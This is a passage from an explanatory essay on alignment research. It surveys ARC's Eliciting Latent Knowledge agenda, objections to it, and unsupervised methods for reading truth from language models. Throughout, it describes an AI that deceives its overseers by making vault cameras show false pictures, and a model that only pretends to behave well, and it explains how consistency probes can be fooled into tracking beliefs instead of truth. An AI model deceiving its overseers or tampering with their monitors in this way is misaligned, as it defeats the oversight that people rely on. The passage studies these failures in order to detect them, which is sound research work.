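The proposal might survive if engineers deleted steps from the explanation instead. The explanation for a successful deception must include something like "the first camera will show a false picture" and "the second camera will show a false picture". Removing one of these steps leaves the other in place, whatever the device does. This would be a repair, and it is the closest ARC's later work comes to one. But nobody has said how to delete a step from an explanation. Matolcsi wondered what the cameras would show if someone deleted the step "gravity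 is constant" from an honest plan.

There is also an ordinary counterexample, which requires no strange concepts or tiny machines. If a robber attacks the cameras and the vault's AI defends them, deleting half of the AI's actions leaves half of the cameras undefended. The picture then becomes incoherent, and the test rejects an honest plan. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepted this as a weakness and had no solution.

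### Did complaints about realism change ARC's course?

ARC's later work differs a lot from the 2021 game, but ARC has given mostly technical reasons for the change. It gave up searching for the simplest explanation because that search doesn't always work, so it was again applying the worst-case standard.

The scrambled human simulator shaped the new plan, though one reader expected this counterexample not to matter in practice. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account of the current agenda, gives the same kind of scrambling as a reason why analysing a finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it forms, before anything could hide it.

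The plan now centres on estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic. The usual method is to run the model on many inputs and count the catastrophes. If a model causes a catastrophe on one input in a billion, a developer who tries a million inputs has about a 0.1 percent chance of seeing one. ARC wants to calculate the rate from the network's structure instead, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC's simplest training method had relied on that assumption.

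An example with whole numbers shows the difference. Let *λ*(*i*) be +1 if *i* has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. To estimate the average of *λ* over the first 2³⁰ numbers, someone using sampling would add up the values for *m* sampled numbers and divide by *m*. ARC's kind of estimator would start from zero, presuming that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the values for different numbers are unrelated. It would then divide the same sum by 2³⁰, because each value it checks corrects the estimate for that number only. If the presumption is wrong, the estimate can be badly wrong, and ARC hopes that in such cases there is always a further argument that would correct it.

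Some of this work addresses problems easier than the worst case. ARC's guiding conjecture concerns average performance over networks with randomly chosen weights. For one simple type of network, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are far from random, so ARC still needs a way to describe their structure and pass that description to the estimator. According to the account, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner" because nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

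#### Objections from inside

Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) is the most detailed criticism of this agenda. Matolcsi mainly worries that some facts about a network have no explanation inside it. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, so any explanation of the model has to include this as a brute fact. But if an explanation can also include as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it can never be used to detect a model that is only pretending. Matolcsi knew of no good way to decide which brute facts to allow.

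Explanations that appeal to goals have a similar problem. We can reasonably explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that the staff are competent and their job is to stock shelves. But in the vault, the explanation "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" fits equally well whether the AI honestly protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

According to Matolcsi, who considered the estimate much too high, ARC's staff usually gave the ambitious plan a 10 to 20 percent chance of success. These objections are about whether the method can work at all, not about whether ARC imagines improbable minds, and several would apply to quite ordinary language models.

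A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the plan had become more ambitious and easier to prove wrong. ARC now wants to explain everything about a purely computational system, such as how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen. It would accept facts without explanation only if they were about the data, and it would prefer simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts should not adopt it. This addresses Matolcsi's example, but ARC has not yet shown that the preference works on a real network.

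*Returning to ARC* divides the agenda into two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely. The other is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he puts at less than 50 percent. He says that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance the Alignment Research Center (ARC) will know within 6 to 12 months. This is a stricter test than ARC's contest offered, because a method could lose the contest to a case that nobody could check. The builder–breaker game has not disappeared, however. ARC's website still refers readers to the ELK report for its agenda and methodology.

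### Consistency without labels in language models

While ARC moved away from reporters, other researchers tried methods based on consistency and simplicity with real language models. These methods share the structure of proposals that ARC had rejected, though the researchers were mostly not trying to refute ARC.

Burns, Ye and colleagues published the best-known early method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It uses no correct answers at all. For each yes-or-no question, the researchers write one version that ends in "yes" and one that ends in "no", and record the model's internal activity on both. They adjust the two sets of recordings so that the final word alone does not give the versions apart. They then train a linear probe, which gives each version a probability of being true. If these probabilities are *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, the probe minimizes

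(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could satisfy it by always giving both versions 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertain answers. Only a probe that gives one version a probability of 1 and the other 0 has no loss.

The probes were 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, on average across six models and ten sets of questions. They also stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged wrong answers. So a very simple consistency check and reporter could find something close to the truth that the model's answers did not give.

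The consistency condition doesn't resolve the tie, though. A person who believes a statement also disbelieves its negation, so a probe that reports human beliefs can have zero loss too. So can a probe that answers "yes" whenever the question contains a certain word. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). For any yes-or-no feature of the questions, some probe that tracks the feature satisfies the condition perfectly.

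Farquhar and colleagues also showed that this happens in practice. When they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to questions about whether a film review was positive, the probes often learned to tell the two words apart instead of the two kinds of review. When they instead inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes often reported what Alice thought. Like ARC's human simulator, these probes tracked somebody's belief instead of the truth, and they did so in an ordinary model with familiar concepts, though Alice was not the labeller and the researchers had stated her opinion in the text. They expected later methods without labels to have the same trouble telling a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

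Burns had partly answered this in an essay that accompanied the original method. A model may contain only a few features that are as consistent as truth, such as what the model believes and what a person would believe, so researchers could find them all and then work out which is which. Choosing among eight candidates takes only three bits of information, far less than labelling every hard question. The banana experiment suggests that there could be many more candidates. The argument also assumes that the model's belief is easy to read from its activity, which the breaker would deny for a large and alien predictor.

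#### Labels that predict each other

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses a richer form of consistency. It searches for a complete set of labels that make sense together, according to the model. The search starts with a few randomly labelled examples, then adds and revises labels to increase a score. The score measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, minus a penalty for contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

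Training the model on its own labels worked about as well as training it on the correct labels in tests of mathematical correctness, common misconceptions and helpfulness. It worked better than training on labels from crowd workers. The team also had the model guess whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, a task it does better than people. People were right about 60 percent of the time, and the model trained on its own labels was right about 80 percent of the time.

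The test of misconceptions bears most directly on ELK because many people get its questions wrong. Popular errors could also form a coherent set of labels, and the search would have returned them if the model could predict each popular answer from the others more easily than each true one. It returned mostly true answers, so the truth was the more predictable pattern for this model. That is good evidence against expecting a human simulator whenever people make regular mistakes. But the model had learned from text by people who often knew the right answers and explained why the popular ones were wrong, and no such text exists about tampering that no person has understood.

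The method can also fail in a way that resembles an ontology mismatch. Wen and colleagues invented a personal preference for poems that mention the sun and tested whether the search could recover it. The search did no better than chance, because nothing about the poems made this preference salient to the model. It finds whatever distinction is most natural for the model. If "the diamond is in the room" were no longer a natural distinction for a powerful predictor, the search would return a different one, and its labels would be just as coherent.

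So these methods work where the concept is already prominent in the model and no rival pattern is more prominent. ARC's counterexamples assume that the concept isn't prominent or that a rival pattern is more so. The experiments suggest that this assumption is wrong for many questions in present models, which gives developers a good reason to try methods that ARC had rejected.

### Using the rejected methods together

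In an appendix to ARC's report, Christiano and colleagues say they too would try defeated proposals if someone handed them a powerful AI with little time to prepare. They would train many reporters, varying the penalties, the kinds of data and the people who label it, and would reject a plan if any reporter's answers indicated tampering. They reason that a reporter that fails on new cases will most likely fail by giving the answer a person would give. When reporters disagree, they would therefore believe the one that gives an alarming answer a person would not have given.

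This reverses the contest proposal to select reporters that agree. That proposal would favour honest reporters only if they outnumbered the rest, but a veto needs only one honest reporter. If each of ten reporters had an independent 30 percent chance of being honest, there would be about a 97 percent chance that at least one was honest.

The chances would not really be independent, because all ten reporters read the same predictor, and concepts that are hard for one reporter to translate are probably hard for the others. False alarms also add up, so ten reporters that each raise one on 1 percent of good plans would together reject nearly 10 percent of them. Christiano and colleagues add that the rule stops working if training rewards any reporter for sounding alarming or for differing for its own sake.

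They would include the penalties for running time, for reading late parts of the predictor, and for working with many predictors, along with the strongest consistency checks skilled people could devise. They would withhold some training data from the predictor so that it could not be sure what the human evaluators could notice. They would also use AI assistants to improve people's understanding as far as possible. The same report gives a counterexample to each of these methods.

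Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that the combination would work in practice against an ontology mismatch, the problem that takes up most of their report. But they thought it would almost certainly fail for large enough models that contain their own goal-directed processes.
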